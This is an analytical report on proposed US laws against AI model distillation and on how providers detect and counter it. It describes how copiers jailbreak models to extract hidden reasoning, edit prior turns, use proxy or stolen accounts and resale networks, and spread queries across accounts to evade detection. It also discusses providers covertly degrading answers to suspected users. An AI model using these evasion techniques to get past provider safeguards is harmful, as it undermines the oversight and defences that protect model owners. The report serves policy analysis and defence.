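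Some research would suffer too. For example, a group in Zurich might want to train a small model on another model's outputs to see whether it picks up that model's political biases. They would need permission to do this with Claude, and the bill has no exception for research. The risk of sanctions would be tiny, but a cautious university lawyer might still tell them to use an open-weight model, and their study would then not cover the closed models that most people use.

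Supporters of the bill can reply that the sanctions are discretionary and reach only foreign entities. Some evidence suggests that officials would use that discretion narrowly. Michael Kratsios of the White House said in July that legitimate distillation plays a vital role in open innovation, and objected to distillation that is large-scale, covert and aimed at stealing American technology (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*). The Rotterdam email sorter and the Zurich study are neither large nor covert.

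This reply works fairly well for sanctions but less well for the public list. Once the assessment has identified an attacker, officials must list it, and the bill gives them no power to leave a company off because its attack was trivial. They might avoid the problem by not looking into minor cases, but then listing would depend on an unwritten rule. Being listed could itself harm a company, since banks and suppliers might drop one that the US government has publicly called an attacker. Because the bill is limited to foreign entities, American researchers and startups have little to fear from it directly, but the people in Zurich or Rotterdam are still exposed.

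The objection is much weaker when the copier used false names or evaded a location block. A building's owner also decides privately, for whatever reason he likes, who may come in, and few people mind when the police remove a trespasser, who knows he is breaking the owner's rules. An honest customer who trains on outputs is in a different position, because he gained access openly, paid for it, and in most cases has a contract that says the outputs belong to him. Public penalties are hardest to justify in his case, where the bill relies most on private terms to determine whether the querying was improper.

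### Did American labs do the same thing?

American AI companies trained their models largely on other people's writing. Johnson noted that critics and plaintiffs in several lawsuits accuse companies like OpenAI and Anthropic of taking that material almost entirely without consent or compensation. If that was acceptable, the critics can ask why it is theft for a Chinese lab to train on the output of American models.

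Distilling a model is partly comparable to training one on public web pages, because in both cases a company uses text that somebody else paid to produce to build a product that may compete with them. But a lab that collects public web pages mostly hasn't signed anything, while a distiller with an account has agreed not to distill, and the copiers the sponsors have in mind also lied about who they were. The charge of hypocrisy is therefore stronger where the bill relies only on a training ban than where it relies on fraud. The charge also doesn't settle whether the bill is good policy, since the government may have good reasons to stop a foreign rival from copying American models even if American labs have treated authors badly.

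### Copyright and trade secrets

The bill wouldn't need to rely so heavily on contracts if outputs were the model owner's property. gentic.news' *Anthropic's Distillation Allegations Reveal AI's Uncharted Legal Frontier* described the use of outputs to train competing systems as largely untested in court, but existing law doesn't look promising for the owners.

Copyright probably gives model owners very little protection. US law requires a human author, as a federal appeals court held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), so text that a model generates on its own is most likely not copyrighted. If a person contributed enough to count as the text's author, the copyright would normally belong first to that person, not to the model's owner. OpenAI and Anthropic also assign to the customer whatever rights they have in outputs. Anthropic does this only for customers who comply with its terms, so it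 could argue that a copier never received those rights, although the rights may not exist.

On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had used Westlaw's case summaries to train a rival legal search tool. The court held that this was not fair use, the rule that permits some copying without the copyright owner's consent. Like a distiller, ROSS used a competitor's material to build a competing product. But people at Westlaw had written the summaries, so there was a copyright to infringe. A distiller who copies text that has no copyright doesn't need fair use, so the ruling gives model owners little help in that situation. The Rio Times reported in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (November 2026) that the court distinguished ROSS's tool from generative AI, so the case doesn't settle how American labs may train their models either.

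Trade secret law gives model owners somewhat more protection. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act protects information from being acquired by improper means if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Improper means include misrepresentation but not reverse engineering. A model's weights are secret, but the distiller never gets them. Anyone who pays can get the outputs. Anthropic's commercial terms even class outputs as the customer's confidential information, which would make it awkward for Anthropic to claim them as its own secret.

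An owner would have a better argument against somebody who used thousands of false accounts. In *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), another federal appeals court held that using a program to copy a large part of an insurance database could be misappropriation, even though anyone could look up individual quotes on a public website. A model's owner could similarly argue that single answers are public but millions of them together reveal something secret. The comparison is imperfect because no number of copied answers reproduces a model's weights, whereas copying enough entries does reproduce a database. The argument also wouldn't help against the Singapore startup, which gave its real name and paid its bills. Against a customer like that, the owner may only have a claim for breach of contract.

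## Other proposed ways to draw the line

H.R. 8283 puts the Singapore startup, which used its own name and paid its bills, in the same category as a company with thousands of false accounts. Under the bill, the size of an operation matters only as evidence of its purpose. In 2026, the White House and other members of Congress put forward three more descriptions of the conduct. These refer to scale often, but none seems to set a numerical threshold.

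### The White House memo

NSTM-4, the memo Michael Kratsios sent to federal agencies on 23 April, is guidance and carries no penalties, so it doesn't need a definition as exact as the bill's. The nearest thing to a definition is a sentence quoted in ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*. Kratsios describes coordinated campaigns that use "tens of thousands of proxy accounts to evade detection", along with jailbreaking (writing prompts that make a model ignore its own rules).

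The memo's commitments, which Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* quotes, are worded more loosely. Agencies will warn American AI companies about "unauthorized, industrial-scale distillation", help them defend against "industrial-scale distillation activities", and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable for "industrial-scale distillation campaigns". The word "unauthorized" appears only in the commitment about warnings. Read literally, the other two would cover a foreign company that distilled a model with its owner's permission. Kratsios almost certainly didn't mean that, since, according to IAPS, the memo also recognizes legitimate distillation, including the distillation services that AI companies sell to their customers.

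The memo doesn't appear to define how many queries or accounts make a campaign "industrial." That does little harm while agencies only pass on warnings, because companies can ignore warnings they don't need. If a sanctions law used the same term, foreign developers wouldn't know how much use could lead to sanctions.

The mention of jailbreaking points to a gap in H.R. 8283. Suppose a customer in Toronto signs up honestly, on terms that don't mention training, then uses jailbreaks to make the model print reasoning that its owner normally hides, and trains his own model on the result. The bill covers getting around "technical" access controls, but he already had access and got around only a limit on what the model would reveal. Officials could argue that this limit is also an access control. But if they read the bill as covering only controls on who may use the service, it probably doesn't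 cover what he did.

### The BLADE Act

Senator Bill Hagerty, a Tennessee Republican, introduced the *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026*, or BLADE Act, in the U.S. Senate on 5 August 2026 with one Republican and two Democratic cosponsors. The Senate referred it to the Banking Committee, whose chairman, Tim Scott, is the Republican cosponsor. The bill has no scale requirement, and the words "large-scale" appear only in its title. Its definition of a model extraction attack is nearly the same as the one in H.R. 8283.

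The sponsors' account of the bill is narrower than its text. The Office of Senator Hagerty's *Hagerty, Colleagues Introduce the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act* (2026) describes attacks that typically get around technical controls, use fraudulent or unauthorized credentials, *and* violate terms of use. The bill joins these conditions with "or", so breaking a training ban is enough on its own.

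A few changes of wording do affect who is covered:

- **Theft of weights.** The Senate bill refers to "such extraction" where the House bill refers to "such querying". The Senate version could therefore cover a hacker who copies weights from a server to build another model.
- **Whose terms count.** H.R. 8283 covers training bans set by the owner "or authorized provider", which might be a cloud company that resells access. The Senate bill counts only the owner's terms. A ban that appears only in the cloud company's contract wouldn't count unless that company also qualified as an owner.
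- **American subsidiaries.** The Senate bill defines a "United States person" to include any company organized under US law and anyone located in the United States. The Shenzhen company's Delaware subsidiary is therefore not foreign. If officials found that the parent had carried out the attack, however, the subsidiary would go on the Entity List along with it.
- **Resellers elsewhere.** To reach the Entity List, an account provider must itself be a "person of concern", the Senate bill's version of an entity of concern. The independent reseller in Vietnam would escape both the initial assessment and the Entity List.

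The penalties differ much more than the definition. Under the Senate bill, Commerce "shall add" to the Entity List every entity it identifies as an attacker, and the President "shall" block the property of everyone identified. He can waive either penalty for a particular person, but only after certifying to Congress that the waiver is in the national interest and explaining why.

The BLADE Act's automatic penalties weaken the best defense of a broad definition, which is that officials would ignore trivial cases. Commerce could still choose not to look for them. But if it identified the Rotterdam shipping company that trained an email sorter against its supplier's terms, the President would have to either freeze the company's American assets or write to Congress on its behalf. A bill with automatic penalties needs a tighter definition than one with optional penalties, but the BLADE Act's definition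 is about as loose as the House bill's.

### The October bill on technical guidance

The House bill announced in October leaves the line for somebody else to draw. As reported by Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, the AI Cyber Defense Act would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that develops technical standards, to write voluntary standards for preventing distillation attacks. Its sponsors are Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, and George Whitesides, a California Democrat. NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and separate it from the ordinary sharing that goes on around open models. (Josh Gottheimer's September bill has the same name but would give operators of critical infrastructure free access to advanced AI models.)

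The bill does specify which foreigners it covers, namely people and organizations headquartered in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, and those working under the direction of companies based there. NIST's director could designate others. Unlike under H.R. 8283, the Singapore startup would be outside the bill's scope unless the director designated it.

Harrigan's explanation of the problem wouldn't help NIST much with the definition. He told Johnson that rivals can stay six to 12 months behind American companies, copy their work for 5 to 10% of the cost, and then overtake them if the US market falters. This objection to free-riding applies equally to a Chinese company that distills a model without breaking any rule. NIST would need another basis for calling querying improper, and would probably settle on false accounts and breach of terms, as everyone else has.

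Having NIST write the definition still has some advantages. Its staff could revise the definition as copying methods change more easily than Congress could, and mistakes would do little harm because NIST's standards are voluntary. IAPS had suggested a similar NIST-led framework in March. The risk is that Congress later uses the definition in a sanctions law. A company deciding whether to slow down a suspicious account can tolerate a fairly high false positive rate, since an innocent customer can complain and get the limit lifted. A definition written for that purpose would be much too broad for deciding whose property to freeze.

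### The proposals compared

The table also includes the narrower test that Maldonado wants in H.R. 8283.

| Proposal | What makes the conduct wrong | What officials must prove | Who is left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 8283 | Evading controls, using false credentials or breaking a training ban | Any one of these, plus the purpose of building or improving another model | American copiers; anyone the owner permitted |
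| NSTM-4 | Covert, unauthorized copying on an industrial scale | Nothing, since it carries no penalties | Small operations; authorized distillation |
| BLADE Act | Nearly the same as H.R. 8283 | Nearly the same as H.R. 8283 | American companies; anyone located in the US; anyone the owner permitted |
| October bill | NIST would decide | Nothing, since the standards are voluntary | Copiers outside four countries, unless NIST designates them |
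| Maldonado | Deception combined with systematic extraction | Intentional account fraud and a systematic effort to extract capabilities | Customers who use their real names; researchers, through a safe harbor |

None of these proposals requires proof that the copying harmed American security, although harm is the main reason their proponents give for acting. Kratsios argued that distillation lets foreign companies release models that seem to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, and that it can strip out safeguards, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*.

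A harm requirement would clear the email sorter at once, but it would be very hard to meet. Just Security points out that the public record doesn't yet show how central distillation is to any particular Chinese lab's work. The memo, as quoted in Defense One (2026), acknowledges that the copies "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Officials would have to work out what a lab's model could do, what it could have done without the American outputs, and whether the difference mattered to anyone's security. They may be able to make the rough estimate for a whole industry that H.R. 8283 calls for, but doing this for each company would probably stall every case.

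### Two cases that pull apart

A three-person startup in Chengdu opens one account under a made-up American name. It collects 4,000 worked answers about bookkeeping and trains a small model on them.

Suppose an AI company in Seoul signs up to use an American AI model under its own name, pays $2 million, and collects 40 million answers to train a model for Korean call centers. Its contract bars "competing services" but doesn't mention training. The American model's owner sells nothing designed for call centers, though its general chatbot could do the work.

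Under H.R. 8283, the Chengdu startup has clearly carried out a model extraction attack, because it used false credentials and evaded a location rule. The Seoul company probably hasn't, because the bill requires terms that "specifically prohibit" training on outputs, and a clause about competing services isn't that specific. Officials could argue that the clause is a contractual access control, but they would lose on the narrower reading of that phrase. The 40 million answers don't help the officials, because they are evidence of purpose, which the company openly admits. If the owner added a sentence to its terms specifically prohibiting training on outputs, collecting another 40 million answers could be an attack.

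The BLADE Act would classify these cases the same way, but the consequences would be harsher. Once officials had identified the Chengdu startup, a three-person company with a bookkeeping model, Commerce would have to add it to the Entity List unless the President intervened.

The memo probably covers neither case. The Chengdu startup was covert, but one account isn't industrial scale. The Seoul company operated at industrial scale but hid nothing, and whether it was unauthorized depends on the same unclear contract. The Seoul company would pass Maldonado's test because it committed no fraud. The startup would probably pass too, since elsewhere she describes the problem as extraction "at industrial scale", though 4,000 answers on one subject could count as systematic on a small scale. Under the October bill, the startup is in a covered country and the Seoul company isn't, but neither would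 face a penalty.

A test based on scale alone would reverse the House bill's results. It would clear the Chengdu startup, which lied but collected only 4,000 answers, and catch the company that collected 40 million without lying. Which result seems right depends on the law's purpose. The startup is the better target if Congress mainly wants to punish deceit. But if Congress wants to protect the American lead in AI, the number of answers matters far more than whose name was on the account. The sponsors talk mostly about protecting that lead, although their bills deal mainly with deceit and contracts.

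### Would a minimum size help?

A minimum size would spare most people whom nobody wants to punish. If Congress set it at one million replies, the Rotterdam company with its 200,000 emails would fall below it, and so would nearly all academic studies. Officials would not need to decide what "compete" means in those cases. H.R. 8283 also requires officials to list every attacker they identify, however minor, and a minimum size would let them leave out the minor ones.

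Proof would also be easier, at least at first sight. An owner can count replies from its own records, but it may need a witness or a leaked email to show what a foreign company intended.

However, the number of queries can only be an extra requirement. A large American bank's help desk might send more queries in a month than anyone copying a model, so officials couldn't tell the two apart by count alone. They would still need to prove purpose and some kind of improper access.

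The most familiar objection is that copiers would split the work among accounts, as the Shenzhen company did. In the campaigns Anthropic reported, accounts averaged only about 670 exchanges each. Congress could have officials add up all the accounts that one company controls, but the company could then hire ten contractors to collect 900,000 replies each. Officials could add those up too, but they would first have to show that all ten were working for the same customer, so the count would no longer be easy to prove.

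Any particular minimum number of exchanges would also be arbitrary. A minimum of 100,000 would cover all three Chinese firms Anthropic accused, one million would exclude DeepSeek, and ten million would cover only MiniMax. It isn't obvious why lawmakers should prefer one of these results.

It is also debatable whether to count replies or tokens. Suppose the Rotterdam shipping company's 200,000 labels are five tokens each, while a copier collects 20,000 worked solutions of 5,000 tokens each. The shipping company then collects ten times as many replies as the copier but only a hundredth as many tokens (1 million against 100 million). Tokens are probably the better measure of how much a student model can learn, but a few thousand well-chosen examples can sometimes teach a narrow skill, and no count measures how well chosen they are.

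A minimum could also spare copiers who are caught early. If an owner notices false accounts and closes them after 60,000 replies, the copier never reaches a million and escapes the penalties. Covering attempts would fix this only if officials could prove how many replies the copier had planned to collect.

These objections are strong against a minimum size that applies to everyone, but much weaker against one that applies only to customers who use their real names and evade no controls. Congress could treat false credentials and evasion as improper at any size, and require a large operation only when the sole complaint is that the customer broke a ban on training. A customer who split its work among accounts in its own name would gain nothing, because the model's owner could add them up. If it used false names, the minimum would no longer protect it. A customer could still split the work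 among real contractors who use their own names, but hiring ten of them would cost money and create witnesses at each one.

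## Finding copying in a provider's usage records

Whichever definition Congress chose, officials would have to show who sent the queries, how many there were and what they were for. The provider, the company that runs the model for customers, holds most of that evidence. The provider is usually the model's owner, but it can be a cloud company.

### What a provider can see

For each account, the provider has a name, an email address, an opening date and a payment method. For each request, it also has the time, the network address the request came from (which gives a rough location), some details of the software that sent it, the prompt, the reply and the number of tokens.

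Copying spread across many accounts is visible mainly to a reviewer who compares them. Any one of the Shenzhen company's 2,000 accounts would look like a busy programmer's. But if the reviewer grouped requests by wording, she would find 3 million problems with the same instruction to show full working. If she grouped accounts by payment card, or by the minute their activity begins each morning, most of the 2,000 might fall into the same group.

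Prompts are the most informative part of the record and the most intrusive to search. Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes an engineer who was building a system for a large Chinese state-owned enterprise with what seemed to be a Chinese chatbot. The chatbot's maker was secretly forwarding the requests to Claude, so the engineer's internal code and live passwords became visible to investigators at an American company.

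The records also have gaps. Some business customers have agreements under which the provider doesn't keep their prompts. Others arrive through a cloud platform or an aggregator, a service that sells many companies' models through one account. The NSA, CISA and FBI warn in their joint advisory of 8 September, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), that aggregators automatically obscure details about the user. The provider may then see thousands of people as one big customer.

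### Measuring the bill's four circumstances

H.R. 8283 lets officials infer a training purpose from four circumstances. A provider can measure all four, but each measurement also flags honest customers.

| Circumstance | What a provider could measure | Innocent activity that looks the same |
|---|---|---|
| Volume and pattern | Tokens used compared with the price of the plan; activity around the clock; share of prompts built on one template | Bulk document processing; coding agents |
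| Concentration on capabilities | Share of prompts that exercise one skill; how often they ask for full reasoning | Evaluation; a tutoring app that shows its working |
| Coordinated accounts | Shared cards, network addresses or templates; accounts that start and stop together | A reseller's pooled traffic; a large office |
| Timing | Surges just after a new model appears, or before a suspected copier releases its own | Customers trying out a new model |

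The agencies advise providers to monitor three things. One is the ratio of usage to subscription price. A customer on a $200 monthly plan whose usage would cost $6,000 through the API has a ratio of 30. The agencies say Chinese companies save money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers, which would raise the ratio. A single programmer would also raise it by running several coding agents (programs that use the model to write and test software by themselves) overnight.

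Another indicator is a new account that immediately runs at its usage limit. Most new customers try a few prompts first, whereas a copier replacing a banned account already has its software ready. A company that has just moved a finished product from a rival provider also has its software ready, so its account can show the same pattern.

The agencies' remaining indicator is "enterprise-scale throughput", meaning traffic as heavy as a large company's. Such traffic is most suspicious when it comes from an account that is supposed to belong to one person. But this indicator would also flag the Rotterdam shipping company on the afternoon it uses the same template to label 200,000 emails.

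Evaluation is probably the hardest innocent use to rule out. A software firm choosing a supplier might run 12,000 programming problems through a new American model on the day it comes out. It uses one template, tests one skill, and asks for full working so that its engineers can see where the model goes wrong. If the firm also splits the job among several accounts to finish sooner and is developing its own AI product, it matches all four circumstances. Evaluators tend to reuse the same questions for every new model, while copiers keep needing new ones, but a provider might need months of records to notice that difference.

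Pooled traffic causes a different problem, because copiers and innocent users can share an account. A homework app may send thousands of students' questions through a single API key. Gray-market resellers known as transfer stations also pool their customers' requests. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that one such network managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. The network broke Anthropic's rules, but that doesn't show that everyone who used it was copying a model.

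### The February disclosures

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all described distillation of their models in February 2026, in very different amounts of detail.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a single campaign of more than 100,000 prompts. The senders wanted Gemini's reasoning trace, the working a model writes out before it answers, which Google normally shows only in summary. They told the model to keep its thinking in the user's language. Google inferred from the wide variety of tasks that the senders hoped to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Its systems recognized the campaign in real time and protected the traces. Google named no lab, and attributed extraction attempts in general to companies and researchers around the world.

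OpenAI made its disclosure in a memo to the House select committee on China. Just Security quotes the memo's main allegation, that DeepSeek employees wrote code to collect outputs for distillation and used third-party routers to get around OpenAI's access restrictions. OpenAI and its partner Microsoft had started investigating DeepSeek a year earlier, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge*. In the memo, OpenAI linked most of the distillation it had seen to China and some to Russia. Nearly every API customer writes code to collect outputs, so the accusation depends on the concealment and on what the employees meant to do with the outputs.

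Anthropic gave much more detail about the three campaigns behind its count of about 24,000 accounts.

DeepSeek's campaign was the smallest, at over 150,000 exchanges. Its accounts had identical usage patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. Their users asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, grade answers against criteria, and produce versions of politically sensitive answers that would pass Chinese censorship. Anthropic said it used request metadata to trace the activity to specific researchers at the lab.

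Moonshot used hundreds of accounts of several types, which made them harder to recognize as one operation. Its 3.4 million exchanges concentrated on coding, data analysis, images, and agentic work, in which a model uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps. The request details matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. The 13 million exchanges focused on agentic coding and tool use. Anthropic identified MiniMax from request details, technical infrastructure and a match between the traffic and MiniMax's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Many app developers also switch to a new model on its first day, so the match with the product plans is better evidence than the quick switch.

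Volume would have been a poor way to detect DeepSeek's campaign, which was smaller than the Rotterdam company's email project. The range of topics is also hard to interpret. Anthropic calls heavy traffic in a few narrow areas a hallmark of distillation, while Google inferred copying from the breadth of the questions. Both companies could be right, because a copier may want one skill or many. But if both narrow and broad questioning count as evidence of copying, an honest customer can't clear itself by pointing to its mix of topics.

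### Seven labs in September

Anthropic's September report covers seven Chinese labs. Its figures are much larger than those from February, and some of the methods look less like someone querying a model to copy it.

| Lab | Exchanges Anthropic counted | Accounts reported | What the lab was after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million, May to July | Over 3,500 at the daily peak | Reasoning traces, software engineering, long tasks |
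| Moonshot | Over 23 million, May to July | 5,380 during one ten-day period | Reasoning traces, partly from its own customers' requests |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July | Not given | Reasoning traces, partly from its own customers' requests |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July | 273 during one ten-day period | Reasoning traces, grading, cybersecurity skills |
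| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April | Over 1,500 | Claude's answers to its own users' past sessions |
| SenseTime | Not given | Not given | Transcripts bought from data vendors |
| MiniMax | Not given | Not given | Exchanges passing through a resale service it secretly owned |

Alibaba's campaign seems the easiest to detect. Its software added the same instruction to every request, telling Claude to write out its reasoning, and at the peak its accounts averaged roughly 860 exchanges a day each. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to another.

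Moonshot's accounts would have been much harder to spot individually. Over the ten days in the table, they carried almost 300,000 requests, fewer than six per account per day. According to Anthropic, these came from Moonshot's own customers, who thought they were using its Kimi model but were getting Claude's replies. The prompts were therefore ordinary customer requests, and a search for repetitive or narrowly focused questions would have missed them.

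Anthropic says Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges to train its models. This matters under H.R. 8283 because a company that only passes off Claude's answers as its own isn't building or improving another model, though it is cheating its customers and probably breaking Anthropic's terms. The requests would look the same to the provider whether or not Moonshot saved the exchanges, so evidence that it did must come from something other than the requests.

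SenseTime's purchases leave even less evidence in the records, because other people sent the original queries. Anthropic also says SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and monitor its training runs, which may be how investigators found out about the purchases.

Part of the case against MiniMax is that its resale service offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and none of MiniMax's own. Anthropic took this as evidence that MiniMax had set up the service to harvest exchanges. But a reseller in China also has a commercial reason to stock only American models, since people there can easily get Chinese ones elsewhere, so the product list is less suspicious than the service's hidden ownership.

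Anthropic attributes the campaigns to specific labs with "high confidence" but gives fewer reasons than it did in February. It often describes what happened inside a lab's systems without explaining how it knows.

OpenAI's next disclosure, *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, has a similar weakness. Published on 30 September, it describes an effort, dating back to at least the first week of July, to extract hidden reasoning. The operators manipulated the model into reproducing the reasoning rather than breaking into a database. Johnson (2026) reported in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI linked a core group of the accounts to people associated with Moonshot but offered no hard evidence.

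### What outsiders can't check

The companies have good reasons not to publish raw usage records, which contain customers' private work and would help copiers avoid detection. But without the records, an outsider can't repeat the grouping of accounts, check how many honest accounts the same method would have included, or test the link to a lab.

The totals are also hard to interpret because they don't all count the same thing. Most of the exchanges Anthropic attributed to Zhipu over ten days were used to clean up material Zhipu had already collected, so they weren't new training examples. Some of Alibaba's accounts carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Alibaba also used Claude for general AI research, and it is unclear whether the 151 million exchanges include that work. An official estimating damage under the bill would need to separate these uses.

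Published accounts of copying don't always agree. The joint advisory says Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model. Anthropic's report of the same month describes the campaigns it found as aimed at its Opus models, and the only attempt on Fable it details is one that Zhipu abandoned. The agencies may have had other evidence. They also list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, although Anthropic didn't release it until the end of September 2025. This is probably a drafting error, but it gives officials good reason to check the underlying records before relying on a published summary.

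### Why most flags can be wrong

Copiers are rare among a provider's customers, so even an accurate test can flag mostly innocent people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a provider has 10 million accounts, that copiers control 20,000 of them, and that a test catches 95% of those. The share of flags that are correct is then

(0.95 × 20,000) ÷ (0.95 × 20,000 + *f* × 9,980,000)

where *f* is the false positive rate, the share of innocent accounts that the test wrongly flags.

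| False positive rate | Copiers' accounts flagged | Innocent accounts flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19,000 | 99,800 | 16% |
| 0.1% | 19,000 | 9,980 | 66% |
| 0.01% | 19,000 | 998 | 95% |

Even when a test wrongly flags only one in a hundred innocent accounts, about five of every six accounts it flags are innocent.

The usual remedy is to combine signals. In this example, there are 499 innocent accounts for each copier's account. If a signal is 20 times as common among copiers as among everyone else, an account that shows it has about a 4% chance of being a copier's. Two such signals raise the chance to about 45%, and three raise it to about 94%.

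This works only if the signals are independent, meaning that an innocent account with one of them is no more likely than other innocent accounts to have another. In practice, they often occur together. The software firm evaluating a new model has high volume, a repeated template and a narrow topic for one innocent reason, so counting those as three separate pieces of evidence would greatly overstate the case against it. A shared stolen credit card would add much more to the case, because firms don't normally use one to evaluate a model.

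A provider could also start by ignoring light users. Suppose only 200,000 of the 10 million accounts are heavy users, and all the copiers' accounts are among them. With the 1% false positive rate, about 91% of flags would then be correct. But the provider would probably have ignored Moonshot's accounts too, at fewer than six requests a day.

### Published error rates

The companies have published a few figures on how well their own detectors work, though they measure different things.

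The most detailed results come from *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026). After Claude replies to a user, the paper's system adds a short instruction asking Claude to report whether the request might be harmful, what kind of harm is involved and how urgently a person should review it. On Claude Fable 5, with a false positive rate of 1%, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger automated classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones.

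These results cover misuse in general and were measured against another classifier's labels, which may be wrong. Distillation is harder to detect this way because the method looks at one conversation at a time. Anthropic's February example of a distillation prompt, which asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show complete reasoning, looks harmless by itself. It becomes suspicious only after tens of thousands of variations have arrived from hundreds of accounts. Self-assessment may be better at catching blunt attempts to extract hidden reasoning, since those are visible within a single conversation.

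Anthropic has a more specialized classifier for these attempts. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese news report by 许 on the company's October announcement, gives the classifier's false positive rate as below 0.1%. If that figure refers to individual requests, a legitimate coding agent that sends 5,000 requests a week could still have up to five of them blocked. Banning any account after one flagged request would therefore be a serious mistake, and Anthropic says it bans accounts when it is confident that a whole set of requests belongs to a distillation campaign or other unauthorized use.

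OpenAI reported that it had six AI attackers try to extract hidden reasoning from its models, according to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026). 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026) reports that their average success rate fell from 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra, released in September, to 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. This is a very large improvement against the attacks OpenAI tried, but the test doesn't measure false positives, so a model could do well on it while refusing many honest requests.

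### Responding to a suspected account

A provider can act without being certain, but it should be more certain before taking steps that would badly hurt an innocent customer.

**Hiding reasoning from everyone** avoids false flags, because the provider doesn't have to decide who is a copier. Claude now shows a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text. In Anthropic's tests, a student model trained on full reasoning from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of fixing software problems, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%, according to 许. In a similar comparison by OpenAI, students trained on full reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity tests, 新智元 reported. Summaries seem to make the outputs less useful to a copier, but not worthless.

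Anthropic also prevents API accounts opened after 31 August 2026 from editing earlier parts of a conversation on its newest models, because attackers often made such edits to get Claude to reveal its hidden reasoning. Because of these measures, some developers had to rewrite their software, and honest users who want to check how the model reached an answer get only a summary.

**Identity checks** are a fairly mild response to a flag. Anthropic may ask for verification when it sees signs of unauthorized resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that don't pass. Most wrongly flagged customers lose only a few minutes, but the check is harder on somebody without suitable documents, or a journalist who doesn't want to give an AI company her passport. Anthropic has also tightened verification in its programs for students, security researchers and startups, because copiers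 most often exploited those programs to open accounts. This partly burdens people who have good reasons for getting cheap or free accounts. Checks will also miss copiers who have convincing stolen identities.

**Blocking requests and tightening limits** can be almost as mild if mistakes are rare. Anthropic sets stricter usage limits for accounts that keep trying to extract Claude's reasoning. Since 24 September, it has also charged for requests blocked by safeguards with a false positive rate below 0.1%. An honest customer will sometimes pay for an answer it didn't get, but the amounts should be small. The main danger is that a blocked request interrupts work at a bad time, for example by stopping an overnight job.

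**Banning accounts** by mistake does far more damage. If a small company's product runs on the API, a ban can take the product offline. Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts over distillation, some of them within two hours of the start of an attack. OpenAI bans entire networks, totaling thousands or even tens of thousands of accounts a week. Banning a whole network makes sense against copiers, who would otherwise carry on with their remaining accounts. But a single error in linking accounts could then cut off everybody who shares an office network or an honest reseller. Copiers also often use API keys stolen from legitimate businesses. In those cases the account did send the suspicious requests, but its owner is a victim and mainly needs a new key.

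The agencies recommend that providers respond to suspected distillation by subtly changing their answers so that a student model learns less from them. Google says it has real-time defenses that can degrade a student model's performance. Anthropic said in February that it was developing safeguards with a similar aim that wouldn't make Claude worse for legitimate customers.

Altered answers are much harder on a wrongly flagged user than a block, because she doesn't know that anything has happened. An engineer who asks for help with a load calculation, for example, might rely on a slightly worse answer and couldn't appeal. At a false positive rate of 1%, the invented provider would give altered answers to 99,800 innocent accounts. Copiers may notice the changes, since the agencies themselves say that Chinese companies use sophisticated quality checks to detect such countermeasures. Few honest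 customers would think to run these checks. A provider should probably alter answers only when it has very strong evidence of copying, and change only features such as style or the amount of working shown, so that the answers stay correct.

Anthropic announced a related kind of silent intervention with Fable 5 in June. Willison (2026) quotes the company as saying that, to guard against use of the model to develop competing models, it would limit the model's effectiveness without telling the user, by changing prompts or adjusting the model itself. Anthropic expected these safeguards to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organizations. Its interventions against distillation attempts, however, would be visible. This is sensible, because customers who can see an intervention can complain about it, and complaints are one of the few ways a provider learns about false positives.

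Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) says early evidence suggests that the company's new methods have cut the data harvested by distillers by about 90 to 99%. Anthropic can measure only the harvesting it knows about, so part of the drop could come from copiers getting better at hiding. But the restrictions on hidden reasoning also apply to undetected accounts, so a large real reduction is plausible. Some copiers may have moved to other companies' models, as Zhipu did when Fable's cybersecurity safeguards hindered it.

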